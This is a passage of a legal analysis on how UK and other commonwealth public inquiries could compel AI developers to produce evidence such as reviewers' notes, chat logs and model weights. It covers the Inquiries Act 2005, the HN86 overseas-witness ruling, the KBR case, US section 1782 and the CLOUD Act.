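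The chair can also go to the High Court when a person has only threatened to disobey, which is useful if the records are about to disappear. After the inquiry closes, the minister can certify the matter to the court instead.

Using section 36 could delay the inquiry, because the court will hear the company's side before making an order. A developer with good lawyers could raise every argument it had about relevance, privacy and jurisdiction. A chair would be wise to save section 36 for records that the inquiry cannot do without, such as the reviewers' notes in the Leeds example.

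### Could a notice reach the model itself?

Investigators who want to reproduce a chatbot's dangerous answer will need the saved version of the model as well as documents. That version consists largely of files containing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Section 21(1)(c) lets the chair require a person to produce "any other thing" for "inspection, examination or testing by or on behalf of the inquiry panel". No court appears to have decided whether this covers an AI model.

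The inquiry would have a good argument from the purpose of the power. If a faulty machine had killed someone, the chair could demand the machine and have an engineer test it, and it would be odd if the power did not cover a harmful product because it was software. "Testing" also describes exactly what investigators would do with a model, and "on behalf of" would let outside specialists do it. Unlike the paragraph on documents, the paragraph on things does not require them to relate to a matter in question, although the terms of reference still limit all the inquiry's powers.

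The developer's best reply relies on the Act's definition of "document", which includes information recorded in any form. A model's weights are recorded information, so they are arguably a document and therefore not an "other thing" that the panel can test. When a document is not in legible form, the Act requires only a legible copy of the information. For a large model, that could mean a useless printout of hundreds of billions of numbers.

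The inquiry could avoid this argument by demanding the disk, which is plainly a thing. But the disk may be in Sweden and belong to the cloud host, and it may also hold other customers' data. Running the weights would also require the right software and many chips, and section 21 does not clearly allow a chair to order engineers to set them up. Giving investigators access to a model that stays on the developer's servers may not count as "producing" it either.

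The developer could also claim that handing over the weights was unreasonable because a leak could cost it a lot of money. A chair would find that claim hard to dismiss if the developer offered supervised testing on its own premises.

The inquiry's reading seems better, because a power to test things would be much less useful if it excluded software. But the reading is too uncertain for an inquiry to rely on it alone. The chair could ask for supervised testing under rule 9 and keep the notice in reserve. She could also use section 21 to require a named engineer to write a statement about the tests the company has already run and their results. The argument over "things" would not affect that statement, because it is ordinary evidence.

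### Australia, Canada and New Zealand

Inquiries in Australia, Canada and New Zealand have powers similar to those of British inquiries, but the ways to enforce them differ. The table compares the British Act with the Canadian and New Zealand inquiries Acts and Australia's Royal Commissions Act 1902, which governs federal royal commissions. Australian states and Canadian provinces have their own inquiry laws.

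| Country | What the inquiry can demand | What can follow a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Oral evidence, written statements, documents, and other things for testing | Up to 51 weeks in prison and a £1,000 fine; High Court enforcement |
| Australia | Oral evidence, documents and other things | Up to two years in prison; a warrant to arrest a witness who stays away |
| Canada | Oral or written evidence, and the documents and things that commissioners think necessary | No fixed penalty for public inquiries; commissioners can compel witnesses as a civil court can |
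| New Zealand | Oral evidence, information, documents and things | A fine of up to NZ$10,000 |

All four Acts cover things as well as documents, so the argument over a model could arise in any of these countries. The British Act's reference to "testing" gives investigators additional support.

Australia has the toughest fixed penalty, and some of its royal commissions can also ask a judge for a search warrant, if the document that set them up allows it. A warrant would help if an investigator feared that someone would destroy records in a developer's Sydney office. New Zealand's fine is larger than Britain's but still too small to matter to a large developer. Canada relies on its commissioners' court-like powers, so a company cannot look up the penalty for refusing and decide to accept it.

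### What a non-statutory inquiry loses

A non-statutory inquiry has none of these powers. The offence of destroying a document the panel would want does not apply either, so a letter asking a developer to stop deleting logs has much less force.

An inquiry without statutory powers also loses control over what it sees. Landmark Chambers' *What do I do* (2019), a set of slides for people who receive requests from inquiries, advises that they can refuse if disclosure would breach confidentiality or expose them to a lawsuit. It suggests asking who will see the documents, how the inquiry will keep them and whether a lawyer can be present when someone examines them. A developer could make its help depend on the answers, and it could black out whatever it considered irrelevant. The Cabinet Office lost its argument for withholding material it considered irrelevant only because Hallett had statutory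 powers.

Local Government Lawyer's *Ministers attacked for setting up public inquiries with inadequate powers* reports criticism of the government for using the 2005 Act too little. An inquiry that starts without statutory powers can still use its early work if it gains them later. The Lampard Inquiry, which is investigating the deaths of mental health patients in Essex, kept the evidence from its non-statutory phase for review after it became statutory. An inquiry into an AI company could start with whatever the company volunteered, but its minister should be ready to convert it into a statutory one as soon as the company refused something important.

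### The proposed duty of candour

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, the proposed Hillsborough Law, would require public authorities and officials to volunteer relevant information to inquiries. The House of Commons approved it in July 2026, and the Associated Press expected the House of Lords to do the same within weeks (*British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, 2026). The Lords held their second reading debate on 1 September, when Alton called for penalties strong enough to punish outrageous conduct (*The Hillsborough Bill*, 2026). The bill had not received royal assent by 26 November, when Parliament last updated its page on it (*Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, 2026).

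Most private companies would be outside the duty, but clause 4 would extend it to some. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), which describe the July text, it would cover a company that had a direct contract to provide a service to a public authority, if that service had a significant impact on the public in connection with the incident. The notes give the example of a company whose defective software causes a scandal like Horizon. Clause 4 would also cover a company that had responsibilities to the public or its own workers under health and safety law in connection with the incident.

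An AI developer that sold a benefits agency a system for assessing claims could therefore owe the duty if the system wrongly cut off thousands of people. If the agency had instead bought the system from a software firm that used the developer's model, the firm would have the direct contract and the developer probably would not. The man in Leeds was using a consumer chatbot, so no public contract would bring his case within clause 4. An inquiry might argue that the developer had a health and safety responsibility towards people its product endangered, but it would certainly face a dispute from the developer.

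Where the duty applied, it would go further than section 21. The company would have to tell the inquiry if it had relevant information. Once the chair gave the company a direction, it would have to point out the most significant material and correct its own mistakes. That would help investigators who do not know which records exist. The duty would also apply to coroners' investigations and to inquiries already under way when Parliament passed the Act.

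Breaking the duty in order to impede an inquiry would carry up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. A company that failed to give the required assistance could also be guilty if it was reckless about impeding the inquiry. The notes give no upper limit for the fine in the more serious cases, so a contractor could face a larger penalty for this offence than the £1,000 fine in section 35. The Lords printed a new version of the bill on 21 October and could still change clause 4, so public bodies buying AI systems now would do better to include in their contracts a duty to assist inquiries.

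## Serving a demand on a person or company abroad

Section 21 of the Inquiries Act 2005 lets a chair send a notice to "a person", but does not specify whether that person can be abroad. In such cases, English courts presume that an Act applies only to people and events in the United Kingdom, unless its words, purpose or context show that Parliament meant it to go further. In 2023 the Supreme Court described the threshold for showing this as high.

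In *KBR, Inc v Director of the Serious Fraud Office*, Lloyd-Jones (2021) bases the presumption that UK legislation is not meant to apply abroad partly on international law, which forbids states to infringe each other's sovereignty. The presumption also rests on comity, the mutual respect that states show each other without being legally required to. Because comity covers more than international law does, a foreign company relying on the presumption need not prove that a demand would break international law. The presumption is much weaker, and may not apply at all, when the recipient is a British national or company, since a state may make rules for its own nationals wherever they are.

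### What earlier inquiries assumed

Several inquiries worked on the old assumption that a notice had no force abroad. Robert Owen, who investigated the death of the former Russian intelligence officer Alexander Litvinenko, therefore served no notices on witnesses abroad and relied on volunteers. The chair of the Grenfell Tower inquiry took legal advice about four foreign witnesses and concluded that there was no legal way to make them come. The al-Sweady inquiry, which examined allegations against British soldiers in Iraq, sent notices to witnesses overseas but acknowledged in its report that a notice "has no reach overseas". Some of those witnesses never gave evidence.

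In the Manchester Arena inquiry, into the 2017 bombing, a witness received a notice while he was in Britain and then left the country. A High Court judge issued a warrant for his arrest, but the police could use it only if he came back. The chair, John Saunders, thought he could not serve a notice on any person or organisation outside the UK. He recommended that Parliament give sections 21, 35 and 36 effect abroad and make disobeying a notice an extraditable offence.

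Saunders was trying to establish both a power to make a demand and a means of enforcing it. A court can help establish the power by reading section 21 more broadly, as the High Court has now done. But only Parliament can make the section 35 offence extraditable, and it would probably have to raise the penalty too. Britain's extradition treaty with the United States, for example, covers offences that carry at least a year in prison, and the maximum for this one is 51 weeks.

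### The witness known as HN86

The retired officer whose case reached the High Court in 2026 is known publicly only as HN86. He belonged to the Special Demonstration Squad, a secret Metropolitan Police unit that infiltrated political groups. He worked undercover from the late 1970s, became the squad's second-in-command in 1990 and ran it from 1991 to 1994. John Mitting, who chairs the inquiry into undercover policing, thought only HN86 could help on some subjects, including who had authorised spying on the campaign over the murder of Stephen Lawrence and what managers knew about officers' sexual relationships while undercover.

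HN86 is in his seventies and has permanent residency in another country. He is still a British national and pays British tax on his police pension. He visits Britain occasionally, most recently for a wedding about three years before the judgment.

When HN86 turned down a video link on 24 September 2025, the inquiry asked for a medical report covering whether he could manage a private hearing with few people present. His lawyers replied that he did not want that either and that, although he was unwell, they were not asking for him to be excused on medical grounds. Five days later Mitting issued a notice requiring him to come to London on 13, 14 and 15 July 2026, and again offered him a video link. The British embassy in HN86's country later agreed to host him if he chose to testify from there.

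A group representing former officers, including HN86, asked the High Court to rule the notice unlawful. Singh and Jay gave little weight to what earlier inquiries had assumed, because no court had heard full argument on the point and they had not seen the legal advice behind those assumptions. They approached the question through four imagined witnesses, each of whom receives a notice to attend a hearing in London and stays away:

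1. The witness lives in England or Wales. Everyone agreed that this witness breaks the law.
2. The witness lives in Scotland or Northern Ireland. The answer is the same, because the Act is part of the law of the whole UK.
3. The witness lives in England but is abroad on the day of the hearing, on holiday or on business. This witness has still disobeyed the notice.
4. The witness lives in England but is already abroad when the chair issues the notice. The notice is still valid, because Parliament cannot have meant its validity to depend on where someone happened to be that day.

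The judges saw no material difference between these travellers and a person who lives abroad permanently. Any of them can still comply until the set time, and the offence consists only of being absent from the hearing room at that time. On that view, Britain was not really applying its law overseas.

Mitting's lawyers had relied in writing on HN86's nationality and developed the argument about the hearing room only in court. That argument draws on the "substantial measure" test from Sheppard, the case about the website hosted in California, and on older cases about crimes that cross borders. In one of these, from 1971, Lord Diplock reasoned that a state cannot complain if another country punishes a visitor for acts abroad that harmed people in that country. Singh and Jay extended his reasoning from harmful acts to harmful omissions.

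The offence takes place in Britain, so the judges did not need to rely on the country's authority over its own citizens. They thought the answer would be the same for a foreigner, and gave the example of a retired doctor or nurse, now living overseas, whose evidence mattered to an inquiry into an NHS hospital. This part of the ruling could be the most useful to an inquiry into an AI company, because it suggests that a chair could send a notice to an American safety reviewer who had never lived in Britain, as long as the reviewer had some connection with the events.

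This reasoning is rather too broad, though, because it would let Parliament order anyone in the world to come to a room in London, and the offence of staying away would always take place in London. Unlike an engineer in San Francisco, the man on holiday in the third scenario has a home in England and lives under English law. The requirement of a connection with the events keeps the power from becoming absurd, and a chair who ignored it could face a challenge under section 21(4) or by judicial review.

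HN86's representatives also complained that the notice had come without warning. The judges held that fairness does not require a chair to warn a witness before using section 21, because the witness can object afterwards. This matters where a warning might lead someone to leave the country or delete files.

It is unclear whether HN86 gave evidence in July. In late April a medical expert had agreed to report on him within six to eight weeks, so his lawyers may have asked Mitting to excuse him after all. *Can a statutory public inquiry compel an overseas witness to attend*, published by the law firm TLT, describes the case and gives the law as of August 2026, but does not mention an appeal or whether HN86 attended. TLT partner Mark Perry is the inquiry's solicitor. The inquiry finished its open oral evidence about HN86's squad in September, according to The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future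 of the Spycops inquiry*. Closing statements are due in February 2027, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Undercover Policing Inquiry*.

### Perry, Jimenez and KBR

The HN86 ruling is unusual compared with three earlier cases about other statutes. In two of them, the Supreme Court refused to let a British authority make demands of people or companies abroad.

| Case | Who received the demand | What it required | Penalty for refusing | Result |
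|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry (2012) | A man whom an Israeli court had convicted of fraud, and his daughters, all outside the UK | Information for an investigation into his assets | Up to six months in prison | Invalid |
| Jimenez (2019) | A British taxpayer living abroad | Information to check his tax | No criminal penalty | Valid |
| KBR (2021) | An American company with no business in Britain | Documents it held abroad | Up to six months in prison, a fine, or both | Invalid |
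| HN86 (2026) | A retired British police officer living abroad | Attendance at a hearing in London | Up to 51 weeks in prison, a fine, or both | Valid |

In Perry, investigators posted the demands to the family's house in London, knowing the family was abroad. Lord Phillips thought letting a public body impose duties on people overseas, under threat of punishment, would be "a particularly startling breach of international law". Parliament responded in 2013 by creating a procedure for asking foreign authorities for help, but did not give investigators the power the court had denied them.

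The KBR case began much as a dispute with an AI developer might. In April 2017 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) sent KBR's British subsidiary a notice with 21 requirements. The subsidiary handed over some material and replied that the rest, if it existed, was with its parent in the United States. The SFO then insisted that the parent company send officers, not just lawyers, to a meeting in London. When the officers said the board needed time to decide, an SFO official wrote the general counsel's name on a notice prepared that morning and gave it to her.

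Handing over the notice in London did not help the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), because it was still demanding an American company's documents held in America. The other four judges agreed with Lord Lloyd-Jones, who gave most weight to the history of the legislation. Parliament had built a system for obtaining evidence through foreign authorities, with limits on how investigators could use documents and a duty to return them. He thought it improbable that Parliament had also let the SFO bypass that system.

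The lower court had tried to compromise by letting the SFO demand documents from a foreign company with a "sufficient connection" to Britain. Lloyd-Jones also rejected that test, because the Act did not mention it, its meaning was unclear, and the SFO did not have a court's discretion to limit its use. In Jimenez, by contrast, the tax authority could use its power only against someone who was or might be a British taxpayer, so the statute itself required a connection to Britain.

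Singh and Jay thought the Inquiries Act supplied a similar connection, and pointed out that neither Perry nor KBR had discussed the cases about cross-border crime. Most importantly, they described Perry as a case about a foreign national abroad whom investigators had told to provide documents, and said that a failure to comply would have taken place entirely outside the UK.

A developer would have good arguments in response. Section 21 does not expressly require a connection, so Singh and Jay had to infer one, and Lloyd-Jones had warned judges against adding tests that Parliament did not write. A chair is also not a court, although the recipient can object and any contempt proceedings go to the High Court. Singh and Jay sat in the High Court, so the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court could overrule them.

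### Does the ruling cover documents kept abroad?

The judgment gives inquiries less clear guidance on obtaining documents from reluctant overseas witnesses than TLT suggests. TLT considers the guidance clear for both oral and documentary evidence. But if a failure to provide documents in Perry would have happened entirely abroad, a developer's failure to send its logs from California looks very similar.

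Singh and Jay discussed section 21(2), which lets a chair demand a written statement or documents by a deadline without requiring anyone to attend. They thought a person overseas could break the law under it, for example by sending the inquiry a false statement or forged documents. A forgery sent to London causes harm there, but the judges did not explain where the omission takes place when a company leaves its files abroad and refuses to send them. They also said that their main conclusion did not depend on this passage, so a later court could give it little weight.

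An inquiry might try to obtain documents by requiring someone to bring them in person. Section 21(1) allows a chair to require a person to attend at a set time and place and produce documents, so a notice could order the developer's head of safety to bring the reviewers' notes to a hearing room in London. If she stayed away, she would commit the same offence that HN86 would.

That drafting helps, but it may not be enough. The SFO's statute also allowed it to name the place where a company had to produce documents, and the SFO still lost. A court ruling for an inquiry would have to explain why naming a room in London was enough when it had not been for the SFO. It could answer that nobody had put the argument to the Supreme Court, or that an inquiry has no treaty system to use instead. Mitting's lawyers made a version of the second point, noting that the Inquiries Act provides no way to seek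 evidence through foreign courts.

The head of safety may also lack control over the notes, because they probably belong to the company. Even if she came without them, counsel could ask her what they said, who wrote them and why nobody called the police. When investigators want information from a foreign company's records, a notice that asks for testimony has a stronger legal basis than one that asks for files.

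### Three developers

Suppose the inquiry into the Leeds attack wants those notes. Its chances depend heavily on how the developer has organised its business.

The easiest target is a London subsidiary with a contractual right to obtain the notes from its parent. Both sides in KBR agreed that a British company would have to produce documents it held abroad. Lloyd-Jones doubted that this counted as applying the law overseas, because the company would only have to bring the documents into the country. A British company should also have to produce such documents under the Inquiries Act, wherever the server is.

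The subsidiary would do better to argue that it doesn't control the notes because, unlike the SFO's power, section 21 covers only documents under the recipient's control. The inquiry should ask early for the agreements between the two companies, which may show that the subsidiary has more rights than it admits.

A developer might have no British subsidiary but sell subscriptions to people in Britain from San Francisco. Lloyd-Jones said that KBR did not concern a foreign company that carries on business in Britain, so the decision does not settle this case. Part of his reasoning still helps the developer. An older power in the Companies Act 1985 expressly covered foreign companies trading in Britain. The SFO's Act has no similar words, which he took as a sign that Parliament had not meant it to cover such companies. The Inquiries Act has no such words either.

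The inquiry could reply that the developer chose to serve British customers, that one of them attacked someone after using its product, and that the public interest in finding out why is strong. These arguments would probably justify a notice requiring a named member of staff to testify. A court might or might not uphold a demand for the files, which the developer would probably challenge.

The hardest case is a developer with no presence in Britain. It might publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and a British firm might use them to build the chatbot that the man in Leeds used. The developer would have the connection with the attack that Singh and Jay require, but otherwise its position would be almost identical to KBR's. A notice for its training records would probably be invalid. A notice telling one of its engineers to come to London might be valid, but nobody could enforce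 it while the engineer stayed abroad. The British firm would have the chat logs and the system instructions, so the chair could obtain those in Britain and seek the training records through a foreign court.

### Laws that state their reach

Parliament can avoid these arguments by stating whom a power covers. Section 21 of the National Security and Investment Act 2021 allows demands for information and attendance to be sent to people outside the UK, including British nationals, companies formed in the UK, and anyone who carries on business in the UK. A developer that sold subscriptions in the UK would find it much harder to claim that such a power did not apply to it.

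The Bribery Act 2010 similarly lists the kinds of people whose close connection with Britain makes them criminally liable for bribery abroad. If Parliament took up Saunders's proposals, it could add a list like this to the Inquiries Act. If the list included companies that offer a service to people in the UK, an inquiry would have the power to make a demand of the San Francisco developer, though this would not make an American court enforce the notice.

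Canadian judges have gone further without waiting for such a list. They ask whether there is a real and substantial connection between the matter and the place whose law the court is applying. This test and the HN86 ruling both draw on Libman, a 1985 Canadian Supreme Court decision on cross-border fraud. Singh and Jay took the idea of a "substantial measure" from Libman, which also established that Canadian courts can try a crime only if it has a "real and substantial link" with Canada.

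The most useful Canadian decision for an investigator is a 2018 case about Craigslist, a classified advertising website based in California. Police in British Columbia wanted records about a user's post. Craigslist had no office in the province, and two judges refused to make a production order. The province's Court of Appeal held that a court could make one because Craigslist did business with people there over the internet. The appeal court considered the distinction between physical and virtual presence artificial. It recognised that the order might be hard to enforce but did not think this removed the power to make it.

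Canadian courts have applied similar reasoning to other online companies. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, although Google had no offices or servers in British Columbia, where the case began. In 2024 a British Columbia judge upheld the privacy commissioner's order against Clearview AI, an American company that had collected residents' photographs from the internet for facial recognition. The judge found a real and substantial connection between the company and the province.

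These cases concerned orders from courts and a regulator, so a commission of inquiry could not assume that its summons would have the same reach. But they show how a Canadian court would probably approach a developer like the one in San Francisco. Subscriptions sold in the province, conversations with people there and a resulting death would all count towards a connection. The outcome would be much less certain for the developer that only published its weights. Anyone in British Columbia who wants OpenAI's records about the Tumbler Ridge killer will face the same test.

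### What a demand achieves when nobody can enforce it

Lawyers disagree about how much the HN86 ruling matters in practice. *Issuing notices to witnesses overseas to compel attendance* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026), a barrister's commentary, calls it a sea change and suggests that lawyers may wonder whether past inquiries could have done more to bring witnesses from abroad. *Summonsing reluctant witnesses* (UK Inquest Law Blog, 2026) calls it a hollow victory for the chair, because British authorities still cannot force an unwilling witness to travel.

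An individual who has ignored a notice could face prosecution or arrest on a later visit to Britain, even a personal one. That risk may persuade a witness with relatives or work in the country to give evidence by video link, but it will mean little to an engineer who has no reason to visit. Coroners have a similar power, but they can fine a witness who disobeys at most £1,000, and UK Inquest Law Blog suggests that few coroners would think it worthwhile to keep checking whether the person has entered the country.

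AI executives travel to London for conferences and to meet ministers. An inquiry could give one of them a personal notice during a visit, which would be allowed even on Saunders's narrow view of section 21. But if executives learn that they could be served this way, they may stop coming and may tell their staff not to speak to the inquiry informally. A chair who is getting voluntary answers would be unwise to risk losing them.

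A company can stay out of Britain more easily than a person with family there, but it may still have property there. If the High Court found a developer in contempt, it could order the seizure of assets within its reach, such as money in a British bank or the parent company's shares in its London subsidiary. The inquiry would first have to persuade the court that the notice was valid, and a developer with a lot of property at risk would have good reason to contest it. A developer with no British assets could ignore a court order as easily as the chair's notice.

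A refusal can also hurt a company that has no assets a court could seize. In the HN86 case, Doreen Lawrence, Stephen Lawrence's mother, argued through her lawyer that the public should know if an important witness had defied an inquiry. Public defiance would be awkward for a developer trying to sell its chatbot to British hospitals or schools, because their managers would have to explain why they were buying from it. The inquiry could also take the refusal into account in its findings, as far as fairness allowed.

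Mitting chose not to serve notices on several other witnesses overseas because he thought pursuing them would waste time and public money. HN86 was important enough to justify the expense, but the court case took until June 2026, more than eight months after the notice. A chair who expects a developer to challenge a notice should serve it at least a year before the evidence is needed at a hearing, and ask the foreign courts for help at the same time.

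## Asking another country's courts or authorities for help

Unlike the chair of a British inquiry, an American judge can fine or jail someone in San Francisco who ignores an order. But when a request comes from abroad, American law mostly limits judges to using that power for courts, litigants and police. A commission of inquiry is none of these, so it often needs help from one of them.

The table lists the main routes. Subscriber details include a user's name, address and payment records. Traffic data show when and from where someone used a service.

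| Route | Who can use it | What it can yield | Usual time | Main obstacle for an inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of request | Courts | Testimony and documents | Months, sometimes more than a year | A court has to send it, normally for a court case |
| Section 1782 application in the US | Foreign tribunals and people involved in their cases | Testimony, documents and other things | Weeks if nobody objects; months or years if somebody does | An inquiry is probably not a "tribunal" |
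| Mutual legal assistance | Police and prosecutors | Testimony, documents and message content | Three to six months for Canadian requests to the US | There must be a criminal case |
| Order under a CLOUD Act agreement | British and Australian police and intelligence agencies | Users' data, including message content | Much faster than mutual legal assistance | Only for serious crime |
| EU e-Evidence order | Judges and prosecutors in participating EU countries | Stored user data | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Only for criminal cases in those countries |
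| Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention | Police and prosecutors in countries that have ratified it | Mostly subscriber details and traffic data | About a month for a direct request | Only for criminal cases, and few countries have ratified |
| UN cybercrime convention | Police and prosecutors in countries that have ratified it | Electronic evidence of serious crimes | No track record | Only for criminal cases, and it needs 40 ratifications |

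### Letters of request

A court can send a letter of request, also called a letter rogatory, to ask a court in another country to question a witness or collect documents. These letters traditionally went through diplomats. Silberman, a law professor at New York University, credits the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970 with greatly improving the process. Each member country has a central authority that receives letters and passes them to a local court, which can compel a witness as it would in a domestic case. Britain, Australia and the United States have joined, but Canada has not.

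The letter must come from a judicial authority that wants the evidence for judicial proceedings, and it must concern a civil or commercial matter. An inquiry would have no judicial proceedings in which to use the evidence, though it might argue that a chatbot company's conduct is a commercial matter.

The Inquiries Act 2005 also gives British inquiries no way to seek evidence through foreign courts, as Mitting's lawyers pointed out. Section 36 might offer one, because the High Court can send letters of request in its own proceedings and could arguably do the same when someone disobeys an inquiry's notice. No court appears to have ruled on this argument, and the foreign court could still object that the evidence was really for an inquiry.

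### Is a commission of inquiry a "tribunal"?

The United States offers a more direct route. Under section 1782 of Title 28 of the US Code, a federal district court may order anyone who lives or "is found" in its district to testify, or to produce documents or other things, "for use in a proceeding in a foreign or international tribunal". Either the tribunal or "any interested person" can apply, so a litigant need not wait for a court to send a letter. Federal appeals courts in New York and Atlanta have held that section 1782 can cover documents stored abroad, so a developer in San Francisco could not rely only on its logs being in Sweden to avoid an order.

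Whether an inquiry can use section 1782 depends on whether it counts as a "tribunal". A Canadian commission failed that test in *In Re Letters of Request to Examine Witnesses* (Ninth Circuit, 1973). The commission was investigating a forestry project in Manitoba, and the chief justice of a Manitoba court sent a letter of request on its behalf. The federal district court in San Francisco appointed the commissioners to take testimony, and they had a subpoena served on James Zeigler, a California resident. Zeigler objected, and the district court reversed itself. It decided that section 1782 did not cover government bodies conducting "investigations unrelated to judicial or quasi-judicial controversies". It also noted that the commission had not cited any case in which an American court had helped a foreign commission of inquiry.

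The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision. It is the federal appeals court for California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their head offices, so its ruling binds the judges an inquiry would most likely ask for help. The ruling also suggests that the section 36 argument would achieve little in America even if the High Court accepted it. Manitoba's letter came from a court, but it still failed because the evidence was for a commission.

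An inquiry that wanted to reopen the question could start with the history of section 1782. Until 1964 the law covered only foreign "courts". Congress then changed the word to "tribunal", and the Senate committee's report explained that this would include administrative and quasi-judicial proceedings, even those before investigating magistrates. In 1996 Congress added "including criminal investigations conducted before formal accusation". In its brief for a later case, *Intel Corp. v. Advanced Micro Devices*, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that the 1996 wording was only an example, and that section 1782 also covers other official investigations if they will lead to an adjudication.

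Intel v. AMD is the best precedent for investigators. Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a chip maker, complained to the European Commission that its rival Intel was abusing its market dominance. AMD wanted the Commission to look at documents Intel had produced in an American lawsuit. The Commission's competition department declined to ask for them, so AMD applied to a court in California under section 1782. Intel objected that the Commission was only investigating.

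The US Supreme Court ruled for AMD in June 2004 because the investigation could end in a decision that Intel had broken the law, and European courts could review that decision. The decision only had to be "within reasonable contemplation", even if it was years away. A British regulator with the power to fine a developer could make much the same argument.

An inquiry cannot, because its report does not decide whether anyone broke the law. It could say that a lawsuit or prosecution will probably follow. But the European Commission based its own ruling on its investigation, whereas a court hearing a claim against a developer would have to decide the facts for itself.

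The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the meaning of "tribunal" in *ZF Automotive U. S., Inc. v. Luxshare, Ltd* (2022), after companies sought evidence for two arbitrations, one before a private German body and the other about a failed Lithuanian bank. It held that a tribunal is "an adjudicative body that exercises governmental authority". An inquiry set up by a minister easily meets the requirement of governmental authority. The court did not need to consider a governmental body that does not adjudicate, but the word "adjudicative" seems to exclude one.

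The federal appeals court in New York had reached a similar position in 1967, when it refused to help an Indian tax official who was assessing a taxpayer's income. In a series of later cases, it asked whether the foreign proceeding involved an "adjudicative function", according to *International Dispute Resolution News* (2021).

An inquiry would therefore probably lose in New York as well as in California. The Manitoba commission failed in 1973 because no judicial or quasi-judicial dispute was involved, and the emphasis in Intel on an eventual ruling is consistent with that. An inquiry could argue that the 1973 decision is old and that the court in Intel took a generous view of investigations, but this argument would be a poor use of a limited budget.

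### The judge's discretion

Even an applicant who qualifies can lose, because section 1782 says only that the court "may" help. The Intel judgment gave district judges four factors to consider:

1. Whether the person who has the evidence is a party to the foreign case. If so, the foreign tribunal can usually order that person to produce it.
2. What kind of tribunal and proceedings are involved, and whether the tribunal or its government would welcome American help.
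3. Whether the applicant is trying to get round either country's restrictions on gathering evidence.
4. Whether the request is too intrusive or burdensome.

AMD won in the Supreme Court but did not get the documents it wanted from Intel. The case went back to the district court, and *AMD Blocked From Intel Documents in Antitrust Case* (Wong, 2004) reported in October 2004 that a judge there had refused the request. The second factor was a serious problem for AMD because the European Commission had filed a brief supporting Intel.

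### Evidence from a related lawsuit

The victims of the Leeds attack might be able to use section 1782 even though the inquiry would fail. If they planned to sue in an English court, they could apply themselves, because that court is clearly a tribunal. They could apply before starting the lawsuit, but they would need to show that they seriously intended to sue.

Their chances would depend partly on whom they planned to sue. If they sued the developer, the English court could order it to disclose its own documents, so the first factor would count against them. They would have a better case for American help if they sued someone else, such as a public body that had ignored warnings about the attacker.

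Once the victims' solicitors in London had the documents, the inquiry could ask for them or serve a section 21 notice. The appeals court in New York held in 2017 that people who have lawfully obtained evidence for one foreign proceeding may use it in another, unless the judge orders otherwise. The victims should tell the judge about the inquiry when they apply, because if the developer later discovered that they had always planned to share the documents, it could accuse them of evading the rule against helping commissions.

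### Mutual legal assistance

Suppose the police in Leeds are investigating the attack. A British prosecutor can send a request to the US Department of Justice under the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty. American officials check the request and take it to a judge. They normally need a search warrant for the chats themselves, so they must show probable cause to believe the account contains evidence of a crime. The developer gives the material to the American authorities, who send it to Britain.

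The same process can produce internal documents and testimony. American prosecutors have used section 1782 for some of these requests, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The argument over tribunals has little effect on these requests, because the 1996 amendment expressly covers criminal investigations.

The main drawback is delay. *Chasing Surveillance Powers, Canada Risks the CLOUD Act Deal It Needs* (Salgado, 2026) describes how the American system became overburdened as more of the world's evidence moved to American cloud services. The system received more resources in 2015, but a 2021 audit still found too few staff and outdated computers. Canadian requests take roughly three to six months. By then a developer could have deleted most of the relevant logs, so the police should send a preservation request first.

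### Why a developer may be unable to hand over chats

Foreign investigators often try to avoid this delay by writing directly to the company. This usually fails for the content of messages, because the US Stored Communications Act forbids companies that provide communications or data storage to the public from disclosing what their users wrote unless an exception applies. The exceptions include the user's consent and an American warrant. A foreign government's demand qualifies only if that government has a special agreement with the United States.

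The Act is less strict about other records, such as subscriber details and traffic data. A provider may voluntarily give these to a foreign investigator, and many do. According to *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a blog post by a Canadian lawyer who helps companies respond to police demands, most big American technology companies voluntarily follow Canadian orders where American law allows it. An inquiry could reasonably ask a developer for the dates a man used his account, even if it could not get the chats.

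Lawyers can argue about whether the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it in 1986 with email and rented computer storage in mind. A chatbot conversation has no human recipient, but the developer does store and process it for the user. The protection for stored data also depends on why the provider can read it. If a developer's terms let it use chats to train new models, an investigator could argue that the protection does not apply. A California ruling of December 2026, discussed later with the Tumbler Ridge records, touches on the Act.

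If the Act does apply, a section 1782 order would not get the chats from the developer either, because American courts have generally found no exception in it for civil lawsuits. Future applicants could cite the case of the publishers suing OpenAI, who obtained millions of ChatGPT logs. But those logs had identifying details removed, and the orders covered a sample of everyone's chats rather than one named man's account.

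Reviewers' notes are a harder case because they may quote users' messages. A note saying that two employees discussed an account at 3pm and decided not to call the police is the company's own record, but the developer may say it cannot legally disclose any user messages quoted in it. The inquiry should then ask for the note with the quotations blacked out.

### Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

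For several years it was unclear whether American warrants covered messages stored abroad. In December 2013, American drug trafficking investigators obtained a warrant for the emails in a Microsoft account. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to provide the emails, which were on a server in Dublin, arguing that American warrants do not apply in Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States.

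Microsoft lost in the district court and won on appeal in 2016. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress settled the matter the next month by passing the CLOUD Act. The government obtained a new warrant under the Act, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding it.

The first part of the CLOUD Act requires a provider under American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is stored inside or outside the United States. In the Leeds example, an American warrant served on the developer in San Francisco would therefore cover the chat logs in Sweden. The Act created no new power for foreign inquiries, but it removed an excuse that a developer might have given the police, that the data was stored abroad.

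### Agreements with Britain, Australia and perhaps Canada

The second part of the CLOUD Act lets the United States make agreements under which foreign authorities send orders directly to American companies. If an order meets the agreement's terms, the company may disclose content that the Stored Communications Act would otherwise bar it from disclosing. Britain's agreement has been in operation since 2022, and Australia has one too.

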